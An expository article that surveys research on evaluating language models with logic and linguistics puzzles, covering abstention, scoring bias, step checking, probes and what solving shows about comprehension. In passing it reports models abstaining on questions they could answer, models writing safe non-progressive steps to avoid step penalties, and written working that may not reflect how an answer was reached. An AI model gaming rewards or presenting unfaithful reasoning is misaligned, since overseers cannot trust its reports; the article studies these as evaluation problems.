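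The wording of the question can prompt this mistake. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) describes a problem in which gpt-5.4-nano had to decide whether "Kendra is presidential" follows from a list of artificial facts. The model proved the statement in five steps when "Unknown" was not an option, but abandoned the proof and chose "Unknown" when it was. When the researchers removed the option and ran the problem again, the model answered correctly. One problem is not enough to establish how common this is, but it shows that a model may decline a question it can answer.

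A test therefore needs both questions that the clues settle and questions that they leave open, asked about similar puzzles. Otherwise a model could get a perfect score by always giving a definite answer, or by always saying "unknown". PuzzTE's ambiguous puzzles already allow both kinds of question, because removing a statement usually leaves some answers settled. A designer could also pair each puzzle with a copy that lacks one clue, and give credit only if the model handles both correctly.

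Reasoning models may also detect a gap without reporting it. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) tested models on questions that lacked a necessary premise. Reasoning models often detected the problem early but hesitated to commit to that judgement. They reread the question, guessed at what the user meant, and wrote two to four times as much as on well-defined questions. Models without a separate reasoning phase wrote less and identified the missing premise quickly. If reasoning models behave the same way on a zebra puzzle with a missing clue, many could reach their token limit, and scoring only their final answers would not show that they had detected the gap.

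A model can have other good reasons to decline. *Honesty over Accuracy* trains models to hesitate, using 80,000 knights-and-knaves puzzles with known solutions. Declining one of these means that the puzzle is too hard for the model, not that the text leaves the answer open. *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025), which trains models to detect unsolvable problems, uses puzzles with no solution. Its generators create some of them by adding conflicting constraints, and programs then confirm that no solution exists. Removing a clue from a solvable puzzle never rules out its solution but can allow others, so a model that recognises contradictions might still overlook a second solution.

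### Just enough evidence

Linguistics olympiads are competitions in which school students work out the grammar of an unfamiliar language. In a typical puzzle, students get sentences with English translations and must then translate new ones. As in a logic puzzle, the text is meant to contain everything the solver needs.

*UNVEILING* (Choudhary, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2025) studied how ten language models did on 64 of these puzzles, covering 41 languages. Two people with experience of the olympiads listed the grammatical features that a solver had to discover, such as word order or a verb ending, and marked those for which the puzzle gave only just enough examples. Models tended to do worse on puzzles with more of the marked features. The correlation was −0.57 for GPT-4o and −0.59 for the largest Llama model, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. It was weak only for the two smallest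 Llama 2 models, which solved few puzzles anyway.

In one easy puzzle, a solver could work out the vocabulary and word order without the last two examples. The extra examples may have helped the models, but the correlation alone doesn't show that they did. Choudhary and colleagues counted the barely supported features instead of calculating their share of all features, so a puzzle could have a higher count because it had more grammar to discover. A direct test would add or remove examples while keeping the grammar and questions the same.

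Majmudar and Filatova (2026), in *Load-Bearing Context*, took 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad and made two altered versions of each, one with a random example deleted and one with a deletion chosen to do the most damage. They measured damage by counting the questions that need a word found only in the deleted example. In a puzzle on Pali, an ancient Indian language, the word *hoti* ("is") occurs in only one example, and two questions depend on it. By this measure, 46 of the 53 puzzles had at least one example that a question depended on.

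The instructions told the models to use only the information in the puzzle and to answer "N/A" if it wasn't enough. The table shows how often they abstained on the 106 altered puzzles. The last column leaves out puzzles on which the model had also abstained before the deletion.

| Model | Abstentions on altered puzzles | Abstentions only after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 | 2 |
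| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 21 |

Claude abstained 10 times after random deletions and 11 times after targeted ones, so its abstentions didn't track how badly the puzzle was damaged. However, the counts seem to cover only abstentions on whole puzzles, while a deletion usually affects only some of a puzzle's questions. They could therefore miss cases where a model correctly wrote "N/A" for one question and answered the rest.

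The models were better at detecting the damage when Majmudar and Filatova asked about it directly. Given the original puzzle, its answers and the altered version, Gemini classified 33 of the 46 damaged puzzles as unsolvable, Claude 28 and GPT-5.4 23. This task was easier because the models could compare the two versions. A model that can identify a gap when asked may still ignore it while solving the puzzle.

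Gemini scored at least as well as before on 21 puzzles that it had labelled unsolvable after a deletion. On a Cherokee puzzle, its score rose from 70% to 90% after the deletion of a supposedly essential example. It may have drawn on the published puzzle or other material about Cherokee in its training data. It may also have worked out the missing word from parts of other words, which the damage measure doesn't account for. Each model answered each version only once, so some of the changes could be due to chance.

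### What carries over to logic puzzles

The finding that models rarely abstain probably applies in part to zebra puzzles, because a model can also give a complete and plausible answer when a clue is missing. But there are fewer legitimate ways to fill the gap. A solver may be able to guess a missing Pali word from related languages, but can't use outside knowledge to work out whether Eric prefers basketball. Logic puzzles also leave no doubt about which altered versions are unsolvable, because a program can list every solution and identify exactly which cells remain open.

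Redundancy also works differently in the two kinds of puzzle. The solver of a linguistics puzzle infers a general rule from examples, so another example makes the rule more certain, whereas the clues in a logic puzzle already prove the solution. A spare clue there adds no certainty for someone who reasons perfectly, but it can provide a shorter route or make up for a mistake. Suppose the six-clue puzzle also included a clue that Eric lives in house 3. A reader could then overlook either clue 2 (Eric drinks milk) or clue 6 (the milk drinker does not live in house 2) and still fill in the grid correctly. The spare clue would make the puzzle easier, but a right answer would be weaker evidence that the reader had understood every sentence.

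Deleting a clue from a famous puzzle could also help detect memorised answers, without the new names and values that disguised puzzles require. If the 1962 zebra puzzle no longer says that the Spaniard owns the dog, any of the five men could own the zebra. A model that still names only the Japanese man may be recalling the published answer. It may also just be giving a single answer by default, so a tester would have to compare its response with its responses to new puzzles with the same kind of gap.

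## Checking the steps as well as the answer

Testers can allow for lucky guesses when they choose questions and score answers. They also have to check a model's steps to find out how it reached its answer.

### Chance rates and uneven labels

The chance of a lucky guess depends on the question as well as the puzzle.

| Question | Chance of guessing right | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What type is one speaker? | 1 in 2 | Bart |
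| What types are all *n* speakers? | 1 in 2<sup>n</sup> | 1 in 16 for Bart, Dave, Rex and Sue |
| Which of *n* houses does one person live in? | 1 in *n* | 1 in 3 for Eric |
| What goes in every cell of the grid? | 1 in the size of the search space | 1 in 216 for the three-house puzzle |

Suppose a model works out a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, and each guess has a chance *c* of being right. Its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)*c*. A score of 60% then means that the model worked out only about 40% of the answers if the task is to place one person in one of three houses, but almost 60% if the task is to fill in whole three-house grids.

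A program can also score well on questions about single statements without reading the puzzle. PuzzTE, the dataset by Szomiu and Groza, includes a question for every combination of house and value. In a five-house puzzle, "The man in this house drinks water" is entailed for one house and contradicted for the other four. The correct answer is therefore "entailed" for 130 of the 650 questions about PuzzTE's complete zebra puzzles and "contradicted" for the other 520, so a program that always answers "contradicted" scores 80%. With six houses it would score 83%, and its score would keep rising as the puzzles got larger.

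In PuzzTE's ambiguous knights-and-knaves puzzles, which leave out clues, 730 of the 940 questions are undetermined, so a program that always answers "undetermined" scores 78%. The complete puzzles are evenly balanced between entailed and contradicted statements, because each speaker contributes one of each. A fairer score would measure a program's accuracy on each label separately and average the results. A program that always gave the same answer would then get 50% with two labels and 33% with three.

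### Solved puzzles and correct cells

Cell accuracy gives credit for partial solutions, but it is a poor guide to how many puzzles a model solved. An incorrect grid that obeys the background rules has at least two wrong cells, because a misplaced value always displaces another. A model could therefore get 34 of the 36 cells (94%) right in every six-by-six puzzle without solving any of them.

*Rewarding Novel Deductions* compares two versions of Qwen3-1.7B trained with rewards that differed in one part. They got nearly the same share of cells right, 59.6% and 59.9%, but the first solved 19.3% of the puzzles and the second solved 54.0%. The first version must have filled in many grids partly correctly, while most of the second version's correct cells were in grids it had solved completely.

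Cell accuracy can be lower than puzzle accuracy. The researchers pool the cells of all the puzzles, so a six-by-six grid counts nine times as much as a two-by-two grid. A model that solves the small puzzles and fails the large ones can therefore get a larger share of cells wrong than of puzzles. This may be why o1's cell accuracy was lower than its puzzle accuracy in Lin and colleagues' tests.

Separate scores for each size avoid this distortion. After training, Qwen3-4B-Thinking solved 78% of large puzzles and got 88% of their cells right. On extra-large puzzles, it solved 20% and got 41% of the cells right. It solved none of the 27 puzzles with six houses and five attributes, and got 20% of their cells right, little better than the 17% that random filling would give.

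### Stopping at the first assignment that fits

A reader who knows that a puzzle has exactly one solution can stop at the first assignment that fits every clue. In the puzzle about Bart, for example, a reader who first supposes that Sue is a knight never has to test whether she is a knave.

This shortcut is legitimate because, if a puzzle has only one solution, any assignment that fits the clues must be it. But the reader is trusting the puzzle's author that there is only one. Solving by elimination, as in the five steps for the three-house grid, proves both that the assignment fits and that no other does, because each entry is the only one the clues allow.

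A solver can also use the uniqueness of the solution as a clue. Suppose A and B each say, "Exactly one of us is a knight." Swapping their names leaves the puzzle unchanged, so if they were of different types, swapping their types would give a second solution. If the puzzle has only one solution, they must be of the same type, which makes both statements false and both speakers knaves.

The same argument fails if the puzzle has more than one solution. Suppose A and B each say that the other is a knave. There are two solutions, and the speakers are of different types in both. But swapping their names again changes nothing, so a reader who assumed there was only one solution would wrongly conclude that they are of the same type.

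A completed grid looks the same whether the model eliminated every alternative or stopped at the first arrangement that fit. To test whether a model can prove its answer as well as find it, the tester has to ask why the alternatives fail and check the reasons it gives.

### Reading the working for errors

In *Step-by-Step Reasoning to Solve Grid Puzzles*, Tyagi, Parmar and colleagues (2024) examined the steps five language models wrote when solving 274 zebra puzzles from a puzzle website. The best model, GPT-4, solved 14 puzzles, or 5.1%, and Llama 2 solved one. These models are now old, but the study shows what testers can learn from the steps and how easily a score for those steps can mislead.

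Mondorf and Plank's annotators looked for kinds of error in whole responses to TruthQuest. Tyagi and colleagues instead split each worked solution into sentences and judged each sentence's premise and conclusion separately. Each could be right or wrong, giving four categories, and a fifth covers sentences without a conclusion. Nine finer labels give the cause of an error, such as an invented clue, a mistake carried over from an earlier step, or an incomplete elimination. The researchers read 150 solutions in batches, adding categories until no new kinds of error appeared.

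The researchers then had GPT-4o label all 1,370 pieces of working. On a sample of 20, its labels matched theirs for roughly 86% of the steps. The most common errors were drawing a wrong conclusion from a correct premise and failing to rule out all the impossible options. Correct deductions came mainly in the first half of the working, and errors mainly in the second. A model could therefore write mostly correct sentences and still get the grid wrong.

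GPT-4o's labels are not always convincing. In one printed example, a model concludes that Zeno scored 69% and UCLA 62%. GPT-4o marks this wrong because a clue already gives UCLA 62%, but that clue supports half of the conclusion and doesn't refute the other half.

Tyagi and colleagues also had GPT-4o extract every match or non-match that a model claimed, such as "Sam – 2015" or "Sam – not 2014", and compare it with the solution. The models' average scores ranged from 0.27 to 0.59, far above the share of puzzles they solved. But these scores have the same weakness as PuzzTE's labels, because in a category with four options, a random non-match is right three times in four and a random match one time in four. A score of 0.59 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many of the claims were non-matches.

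Telling GPT-4 about the typical errors didn't help it avoid them. It solved 12 of 60 puzzles of the smallest size with the standard prompt, and 10 when the prompt included feedback based on the error categories.

### Checking each step with a solver

A solver can check steps more reliably than a language model can, if the model solving the puzzle writes each step in a formal language as well as in words. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* uses the solver Z3 for this. The table shows how Z3 would classify possible next steps in the three-house puzzle after a model has established that milk is in house 3.

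| Next step | Classification |
|---|---|
| Eric lives in house 3 | valid and new |
| Milk is not in house 1 | valid, but already follows from the previous step |
| Eric drinks milk | valid, but repeats clue 2 |
| Tea and water are in different houses | valid, but follows from the background rules alone |
| Arnold lives in house 3 | contradicts the clues |

A step is valid in this system if the clues and background rules entail it. When a puzzle has only one solution, the clues and rules entail every true statement about the grid. A model could therefore begin with "Peter lives in house 1" and get credit for a valid new step without giving a reason. The solver confirms that the step is true but doesn't check whether the model had grounds for it. A stricter test would give the solver only the clues and earlier steps that the model cites. For example, clues 4 and 6 are enough to put milk in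 house 3, but clue 1 alone doesn't put Peter in house 1.

The researchers used these classifications as rewards in reinforcement learning. A right answer earns 0.60 points, and correct formatting up to 0.25. If the model's translation of the clues is consistent, it can also gain 0.40 for new valid steps and 0.30 for steps that agree with its final answer, and lose 0.15 for contradictions. A wrong answer halves these step rewards. If each component ranges from 0 to 1, a correctly formatted response with perfect steps but a wrong answer gets 0.60, while one with a right answer but no credit for steps gets 0.85.

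The table shows the percentage of 700 ZebraLogic puzzles solved after each of three kinds of training. The figures for the answer-only reward come from the better of two prompt formats.

| Model | Answer-only reward | Step rewards, none for new deductions | All step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.6 | 19.3 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 67.3 | 61.4 | 73.7 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 49.0 | 53.7 | 55.7 |
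| Qwen3-8B | 70.9 | 69.4 | 77.9 |

For three of the four models, rewarding steps without rewarding new deductions gave worse results than rewarding only the answer. A model can avoid contradictions by making safe statements that add nothing new, so it needs a reward for making progress. With all the step rewards, the models' accuracy on knights-and-knaves puzzles was also 8 to 16 percentage points higher than with the answer-only reward.

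The reward for new deductions also made the working shorter. When Qwen3-4B-Thinking solved a puzzle, it averaged 22 steps with this reward and 35 without it. When it failed, it wrote 9 steps instead of 49, and contradictions fell from 6.8 to 0.5 per 100 steps. Even in failed attempts, 99% of the steps that the solver could read were valid. A model can therefore write almost only valid steps and still give a wrong grid, for example by stopping too early and guessing the rest.

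The solver checks the steps against the model's own translation of the clues, so it can approve steps based on a misreading, such as a dropped "not" in clue 1 of the three-house puzzle. The model then doesn't earn the reward for a right answer, but the step check doesn't show why.

### Finding faults in long working

A solver that treats each step as a plain statement can't properly judge reasoning from suppositions. In the puzzle about Bart, "Rex is a knave" is false, but it follows from the supposition that Bart is a knight. The solver would reject it unless the model wrote, "If Bart is a knight, Rex is a knave."

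Li and colleagues' system, ARBOR, reconstructs the state of a model's reasoning, including its suppositions. A language model first labels each step as one of seven operations, such as deriving a result, opening a supposition, checking a result or rejecting a branch. In the researchers' tests, at least 89% of these labels were right or close enough for the next stage. An ordinary program then builds a tree of results and suppositions and compares each step with what the reasoning being checked had established by that point, to find the first fault and any later ones.

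In one example, Qwen3-8B splits a zebra puzzle into two cases at step 66. At step 90 it contradicts the assumption of the first case, although it doesn't reject that case until step 112. ARBOR flags step 90. A process reward model, a language model trained to score individual steps, misses step 90 and flags the correct rejection at step 112.

In 60% of its attempts at ZebraLogic puzzles, Qwen3-8B derived at least one result that its established results didn't permit. It never checked 59% of these faulty results, wrongly approved another 36% on the first check, and caught only about 5% on that check.

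Most of the faulty steps did not affect the answer, because the answer depended on only 6% of them. Still, 15% of the right answers and 35% of the wrong ones depended on at least one faulty step. The 35% figure is less certain, because most failed attempts ran out of tokens and only about 80 ended in a wrong grid.

Four language researchers reviewed a sample of the flagged steps from zebra puzzles, arithmetic puzzles and planning tasks. They confirmed 78% of the steps that ARBOR had flagged as unsupported deductions, compared with 9% of the steps that the process reward model had flagged. They confirmed only 32% of the cases that ARBOR had flagged as abandoning a promising branch.

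ARBOR's fault rates are also weak predictors of which finished zebra answers are wrong. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.67, while five simpler signals together scored 0.75. A faulty step is not necessarily the cause of a wrong answer, and Li and colleagues caution against treating the labels as the true explanation of why a model reasons as it does.

### Internal states before and after the working

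A tester can also look for the answer inside the model. In *Reasoning as State Transition*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model's internal state reveals about the answer to a zebra puzzle before the model writes anything. They used probes, small classifiers of the kind Xie, Huang and colleagues had used in their memorisation study.

They trained a probe to predict the answer from the final layer of Qwen2.5-7B, immediately after the model read the question. The model was trained on general text but had no further training to follow instructions or reason at length. The table shows the probe's percentage accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The untrained network had the same design but random parameters, so the probe's accuracy on it shows how much the probe could learn by itself.

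| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choosing the most common answer | 40.0 | 28.6 | 22.2 |
| Probe on an untrained network | 43.3 | 31.0 | 25.0 |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-7B | 78.9 | 49.6 | 37.0 |

The model's internal state evidently contains some information about the answer before the model writes out any steps, though less for harder puzzles. This information does not have to come from a full solution, since partial progress with the clues would make some options more likely than others.

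Further training improved the models' written answers much more than it improved this initial state. On the zebra questions, probe accuracy rose by at most 5.3 percentage points, while the largest gains in answer accuracy ranged from 13 to 33 points, depending on question type and difficulty. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the training mainly taught the models to make better use of their working.

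The initial state also barely predicted whether a model would answer correctly. On hard true-or-false zebra questions, the prediction scored 0.55 for a model trained to follow instructions and 0.51 for one trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, where 0.5 is chance. After the models had written out their working, the scores rose to 0.86 and 0.62. This suggests that the models weren't simply writing down an answer that was fixed at the start. But the rise is partly expected, because the working often states the answer by the end, and a probe may detect little more than that.

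To find out what changed the internal state, Zhang and colleagues gave the instruction-trained model text from different sources. Rows of dots, repetitions of the question and reasoning about an unrelated problem didn't improve the probe's accuracy. When the model received relevant reasoning written by another model, its internal state became more like the other model's. The content of the reasoning therefore mattered, not just the extra computation.

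### Working that another model can use

In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's working contains deductions that another model can use. They gave four weaker models the working of three stronger ones. The weaker models solved between 8% and 62% of a set of ZebraLogic puzzles by themselves, but with the complete working they came within 3.6 percentage points of the stronger models on average.

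The weaker models could have copied the answer, so Cheng and colleagues also divided the working into ten parts and revealed them one at a time. When a weaker model had to answer immediately, an average of 83% of the answer's components had appeared by the time it first got a puzzle right. When it could continue reasoning, the average was 38%. The partial working evidently contained results that the weaker models could build on.

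This shows that the text is useful to a reader, but not that the model used it to reach its answer. Cheng and colleagues cite several earlier studies to support the point that a model's written working may not reflect its internal computation. A model that remembers the solution to the 1962 zebra puzzle could write a derivation to match, and a solver would accept every step, because the clues do entail the solution. A model can also give the right answer after a faulty step because it reached the answer in a way it didn't write down.

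A tester can check whether an answer depends on a particular step by changing the step and letting the model continue. In the three-house puzzle, the tester could replace "milk is in house 3" with "milk is in house 1". If the model still gives the correct grid without returning to the clues to fix the error, it didn't get the grid from that step.

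## What a solved puzzle shows about understanding language

Even if a model fills in a new zebra grid correctly, and a tester confirms that it worked out the answer from the clues, whether it understood the text depends on what "understand" means. According to *The Singleton Fallacy*, a paper about critiques of language models, some critics who deny that models understand language never define the word, while others define it precisely, as retrieving the intent behind an expression. Researchers who design reading tests have proposed fuller definitions, and the puzzles fit some of them much better than others.

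### Definitions of comprehension

In *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension*, Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues (2020) argued that test designers had looked for questions that would be hard for machines, when they should first have decided what information a machine ought to get from a text. Dunietz and colleagues compared this approach to training as a sprinter by copying whichever gym exercises look difficult.

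For short stories, they proposed asking where things are, what happens when, what causes what, and why the characters act as they do. In their example, a dog called Rover runs out into the rain and straight back inside. A reader who understands the story knows where Rover is at each point, and that he came in because he didn't want to get rained on.

A zebra puzzle covers only the first of these topics. It describes no events and gives no reasons for where people live. In a knights-and-knaves puzzle people do speak, but the knaves lie by definition and gain nothing from it. Dunietz and colleagues also objected to building tests around chains of inference. They argued that the facts a machine can extract matter for an application, regardless of whether a fact takes "zero inference steps or seven." By that standard, the eliminations and nested suppositions that make a puzzle hard don't make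 it a better test of comprehension.

To show how much a reading score can hide, one study added 201 multiple-choice questions about two stories from a collection of English exams for Chinese school students. XLNet, a leading language model of 2019, scored about 82% on the collection's own questions but only 37% on the new ones. Guessing would give 15%, and two people averaged 96%. When credit required correct answers to differently worded versions of the same question, XLNet's score fell to 20%, while the people still averaged 93%. XLNet is long out of date, but a puzzle tester could apply the same method by rewording each clue.

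*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) defines memorisation, comprehension and reasoning differently. Memorisation is reproducing a text almost word for word. Comprehension is answering from learned associations that survive rewording, such as the link between "where the people were" and "populated areas". Reasoning is a search in which the next step and the stopping point both depend on the results of earlier steps.

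Under this scheme, naming the zebra's owner from memory is memorisation, and solving the three-house puzzle from its clues is reasoning, which goes beyond comprehension. But Nwadike and colleagues warn that a model that has practised on 10,000 similar problems may solve the next one by familiar association. That is plausible for an island with two inhabitants, but less so for a large grid, where the number of steps varies greatly from puzzle to puzzle. Their "comprehension" also requires much less than the everyday kind, since a reader can't work out from an association between "cook" and "milk" which of the two is on the left.

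Paritosh and Marcus (2016), in *Toward a Comprehension Challenge, Using Crowdsourcing as a Tool*, define comprehension more broadly as grasping a text as a connected whole. They hold that a test should cover everything people would expect one another to learn or infer from the text. A zebra puzzle meets this requirement unusually well because its completed grid answers almost any question about the houses. The grid can do this only because the text contains so little.

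Paritosh and Marcus also cite nine reading skills that a researcher named Davis listed in 1944. The puzzles call for about half of them.

| Skill | Part it plays in the puzzles |
|---|---|
| Knowing what words mean | Essential for "left", "or" and "knave", but hardly for "milk" |
| Choosing the meaning that suits the context | Rarely needed |
| Following the text's organisation and references | Needed to track names and phrases such as "the cook" |
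| Finding the main thought | None |
| Answering questions the text answers directly | Needed, but far from enough |
| Answering questions the text answers in other words | Needed occasionally |
| Drawing inferences | Central |
| Recognising literary devices, tone and mood | None |
| Inferring the writer's purpose and point of view | None |

### The case for counting a solution as understanding

The best argument for the puzzles is that their answers depend on the exact meaning of small words and on word order. Clue 4 of the three-house puzzle is "The cook lives immediately to the left of the milk drinker". If the cook and the milk drinker are swapped in that sentence, the words are the same, but Eric now lives in house 1 instead of house 3, and Arnold and Peter could live in the other two houses in either order. A program that registered only which words a clue contains could not tell the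 two versions apart.

Winograd schemas, another kind of test that Paritosh and Marcus describe, use a similar idea. In one example, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because "it" is too big, and the reader has to say what "it" refers to. Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. A guess is right half the time, far more often than a guess at a whole grid. But the schema requires some knowledge of how objects fit into one another, while the grid requires almost none.

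If a model regularly solves new puzzles of a reasonable size, luck and word matching cannot explain its success. It must have worked out which arrangements each clue allows, and knowing when a sentence would be true is a large part of knowing what it means. The puzzles are also a good test if understanding is defined as retrieving intent, because the writer of a clue intends little more than to rule out some arrangements.

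### A grammar, some labels and ten patterns

One objection is that a program can pass without understanding English in any ordinary sense, as Groza and Niţu's hand-written grammar did on about four in five of its knights-and-knaves puzzles. A defender could reply that the program understands only a tiny part of English. But then the same score means different things for a person and a program. Dunietz and colleagues note that we can assume a great deal about what people must know to pass a test, but can't assume the same of a machine. Someone who solves a zebra puzzle can almost certainly follow a letter from a friend. A language model usually can too, but we know that from giving it letters, not from its puzzle score.

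Another objection is that the names and attributes in a puzzle are interchangeable labels. The puzzle works equally well if the three drinks have nonsense names, so solving it doesn't show that a model knows what milk is. This is partly an advantage, because the puzzle can test understanding of logical words separately from knowledge about the world.

For models, though, the labels may matter. *Evaluating Implicit Biases in LLM Reasoning through Logic Grid Puzzles* (2025) compares puzzles whose solutions fit social stereotypes with counterparts whose solutions go against them. In one example, a Llama model reasoned correctly through the stereotypical version but not its counterpart. It solved both versions in a second example and made mistakes on the stereotypical one in a third. Three examples can't establish how common the effect is. If it is common, a puzzle partly tests whether a model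 can ignore the associations of words, which often help in ordinary reading.

The most damaging objection is that generated puzzles use a narrow range of language. *In-Place Feedback* (2025) describes the clues in ZebraLogic as coming from a fixed inventory, and NeuralExactCover needed only ten functions to translate them. None of the six clues in the three-house example contains "each", "only", "except" or "at least", the kind of words that made Lev and colleagues' exam puzzles hard to translate. Knights-and-knaves generators mostly combine two nouns with "and", "or", "not" and "if".

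The argument from small words therefore applies only to the few small words the templates use. Generating another thousand puzzles doesn't extend it to more words, and neither does translating the templates into another language, as Bruun and Smart did. To find out whether a model reads well outside these patterns, a tester needs puzzles that people wrote.

### Puzzles that people wrote for one another

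*PUZZLING-BENCH* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects 23,777 puzzles from Puzzling Stack Exchange, a website where people post puzzles for others to solve. They include riddles, ciphers, wordplay, mathematics and logic grids. The person who posted each puzzle had marked an answer as correct.

Nine models tried 255 of the text-only puzzles, without tools. The table shows the percentage they solved, overall and for three of the labels that the site's users attach to puzzles. "Logical deduction" is the closest to zebra and knights-and-knaves puzzles. In an "enigmatic" puzzle, the solver usually has to work out what to do.

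| Model | All (255) | Logical deduction (20) | Riddles (89) | Enigmatic (32) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 74.8 | 68.4 | 84.3 | 55.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.1 | 85.0 | 67.4 | 50.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.9 | 94.1 | 61.7 | 35.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 60.7 | 77.8 | 66.3 | 35.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.0 | 65.0 | 66.3 | 40.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 51.1 | 60.0 | 66.3 | 20.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49.8 | 72.2 | 53.5 | 21.4 |
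| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 47.8 | 75.0 | 50.6 | 21.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28.3 | 60.0 | 29.2 | 15.6 |

Every model did better on logical deduction than on enigmatic puzzles. Haiku 4.5 solved 60% of the deduction puzzles but only 29% of the enigmatic ones, so a model's skill at deduction is a poor guide to how it will do on other puzzles. There were only 20 deduction puzzles, so each deduction score has a standard error of roughly ten points, and differences between models with similar scores mean little.

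Some of the puzzles came with hints from their authors. When Sharma and colleagues reran the two best models without the hints, GPT-6.1's score on these puzzles fell from 55.3% to 44.7%, and Opus 5.5's fell from 50% to 35%. These are net losses of only four and six puzzles, nearly all of which had two or more hints. On puzzles that never had hints, the scores changed by at most 1.4 points between runs.

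In a minimal zebra puzzle, every clue is needed to prove the answer. A hint instead helps the solver guess what the puzzle's author had in mind, and the puzzle is in principle complete without it. Generated puzzles hardly test the ability to guess an author's intent.

It is also much harder to score. One riddle that no model solved describes something that is gone before you know it and yet goes on and on. The riddle author's answer was "pi", a pun on "pie". GPT-6.1 and Opus 5.5 both answered "time", which fits about as well. Sharma and colleagues estimate that about 5% of the puzzles have more than one valid answer, but their scoring credits only the accepted one. About half of the answers counted as correct didn't match the reference answer word for word, so a language model had to judge them. When three different models acted as judges, they agreed on at least 95% of verdicts.

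These results support the objection that generated puzzles leave out much of what people do with language. They don't show that the models misread the human-written puzzles, since many of those also require obscure knowledge, code-breaking or a lucky idea.

### The dispute over simple statements

A more direct test of reading would use short texts that need almost no search. In *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2023) asked seven models, for example, whether Mary deceived Lucy, given that John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary. As with puzzle clues, the reader has to track several names and one relation between them.

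The models as a group did no better than chance, although GPT-4 averaged 83%. The models also often changed their answers when asked again. The 400 people who took the same test scored about 90% and rarely changed their answers. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models don't understand language the way people do, and suggested that they lack a mechanism for building the meaning of a sentence from its parts.

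*A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements as Well or Better Than Humans* (Rakshit, Hu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 120 people. The half who saw the statements and the question together scored 85%, while the half who saw the question only after the statements had disappeared scored 73%. An earlier version of the study, *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025), put GPT-4 at 81% and Falcon, another of the original models, at 76%, so both scored higher than the people who couldn't reread the statements and lower than those who could.

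For judging puzzles, the 85% from the version with rereading is the better benchmark, because a model has the whole text available while it answers, and anyone solving a zebra puzzle constantly goes back to the clues. Rakshit and colleagues consider the version without rereading fairer, because people normally hear or read a sentence once. By the 85% benchmark, the original finding holds for the models of 2023 but not for the later reasoning models o1-mini and GPT-5, which answered every question correctly.

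The reanalysis also casts doubt on some of the answers scored as correct. In one item, Mary kisses Alice and Cleo, and the question is whether Mary was kissed. The expected answer was "no". In logic-puzzle terms, the answer is undetermined, because the text leaves open whether anyone kissed her. People and the weaker models both made more errors on verbs like "kiss", which appeared in 40% of the items. One model replied that the text didn't settle whether Molly had hugged John, and Dentella and colleagues marked it wrong.

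Rakshit and colleagues had 350 people review the models' 840 longer answers. For 191 answers that the original study had marked wrong, at least 80% of the reviewers thought they were right. The reverse was true for 54 answers. The original study had therefore underestimated the models by a net 137 answers.

Critics have since tested models on harder sentences. In *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT* (December 2025), Murphy, Leivada and colleagues tested o3-mini at high effort. It handled simple pronouns but accepted a sentence with a missing verb and "Fewer athletes have been to Beijing than I have", which makes no sense on inspection. Yet o3-mini solved most of ZebraLogic, so solving zebra puzzles evidently doesn't require judging such sentences correctly. People are also bad at judging them. When Rakshit and colleagues asked people to rate seven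 sentences of this sort, the average ratings contradicted the linguists' verdicts on six.

Rakshit and colleagues recommend distinguishing logical competence from the way people ordinarily understand one another. The puzzles test logical competence, and in places they penalise ordinary understanding. For example, a friend who hears that Mary kissed Alice may reasonably suppose that Alice kissed her back, but a puzzle solver must not assume this.

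### What a wrong answer shows

A wrong answer shows much less about comprehension than a right one, because many other things can cause it. Flamant and colleagues examined the 248 ZebraLogic puzzles that their pair of linked models failed in one run. In 65% of the failures, the model that writes constraints for a solver used a name that didn't match the list it had to choose from. In 24% the output broke off too early, and in only 9% did the constraints contradict one another. A person could make the first kind of error, such as writing "photographer" on a form that required "photography", without misunderstanding anything. In *Rewarding Novel Deductions*, too, missing answers and grids with the wrong headings were among the main causes of failure.

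A mistake in a model's working may come from misreading the puzzle or from faulty inference. *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* separates misunderstood problem statements from "partial deduction", in which a model draws one conclusion where several follow. The error schemes of Tyagi and colleagues and of *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) both have a separate category for mistakes carried over from earlier steps. One bad elimination near the start can produce a dozen false statements later, so counting them all alike would exaggerate the model's trouble with reading.

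Besides raising the output limit or letting a solver do the inference, testers can ask about one clue at a time to narrow down the cause of a wrong answer. If a model puts Eric in the wrong house but correctly identifies who lives immediately to the left of whom, the error arose after it read the clue.
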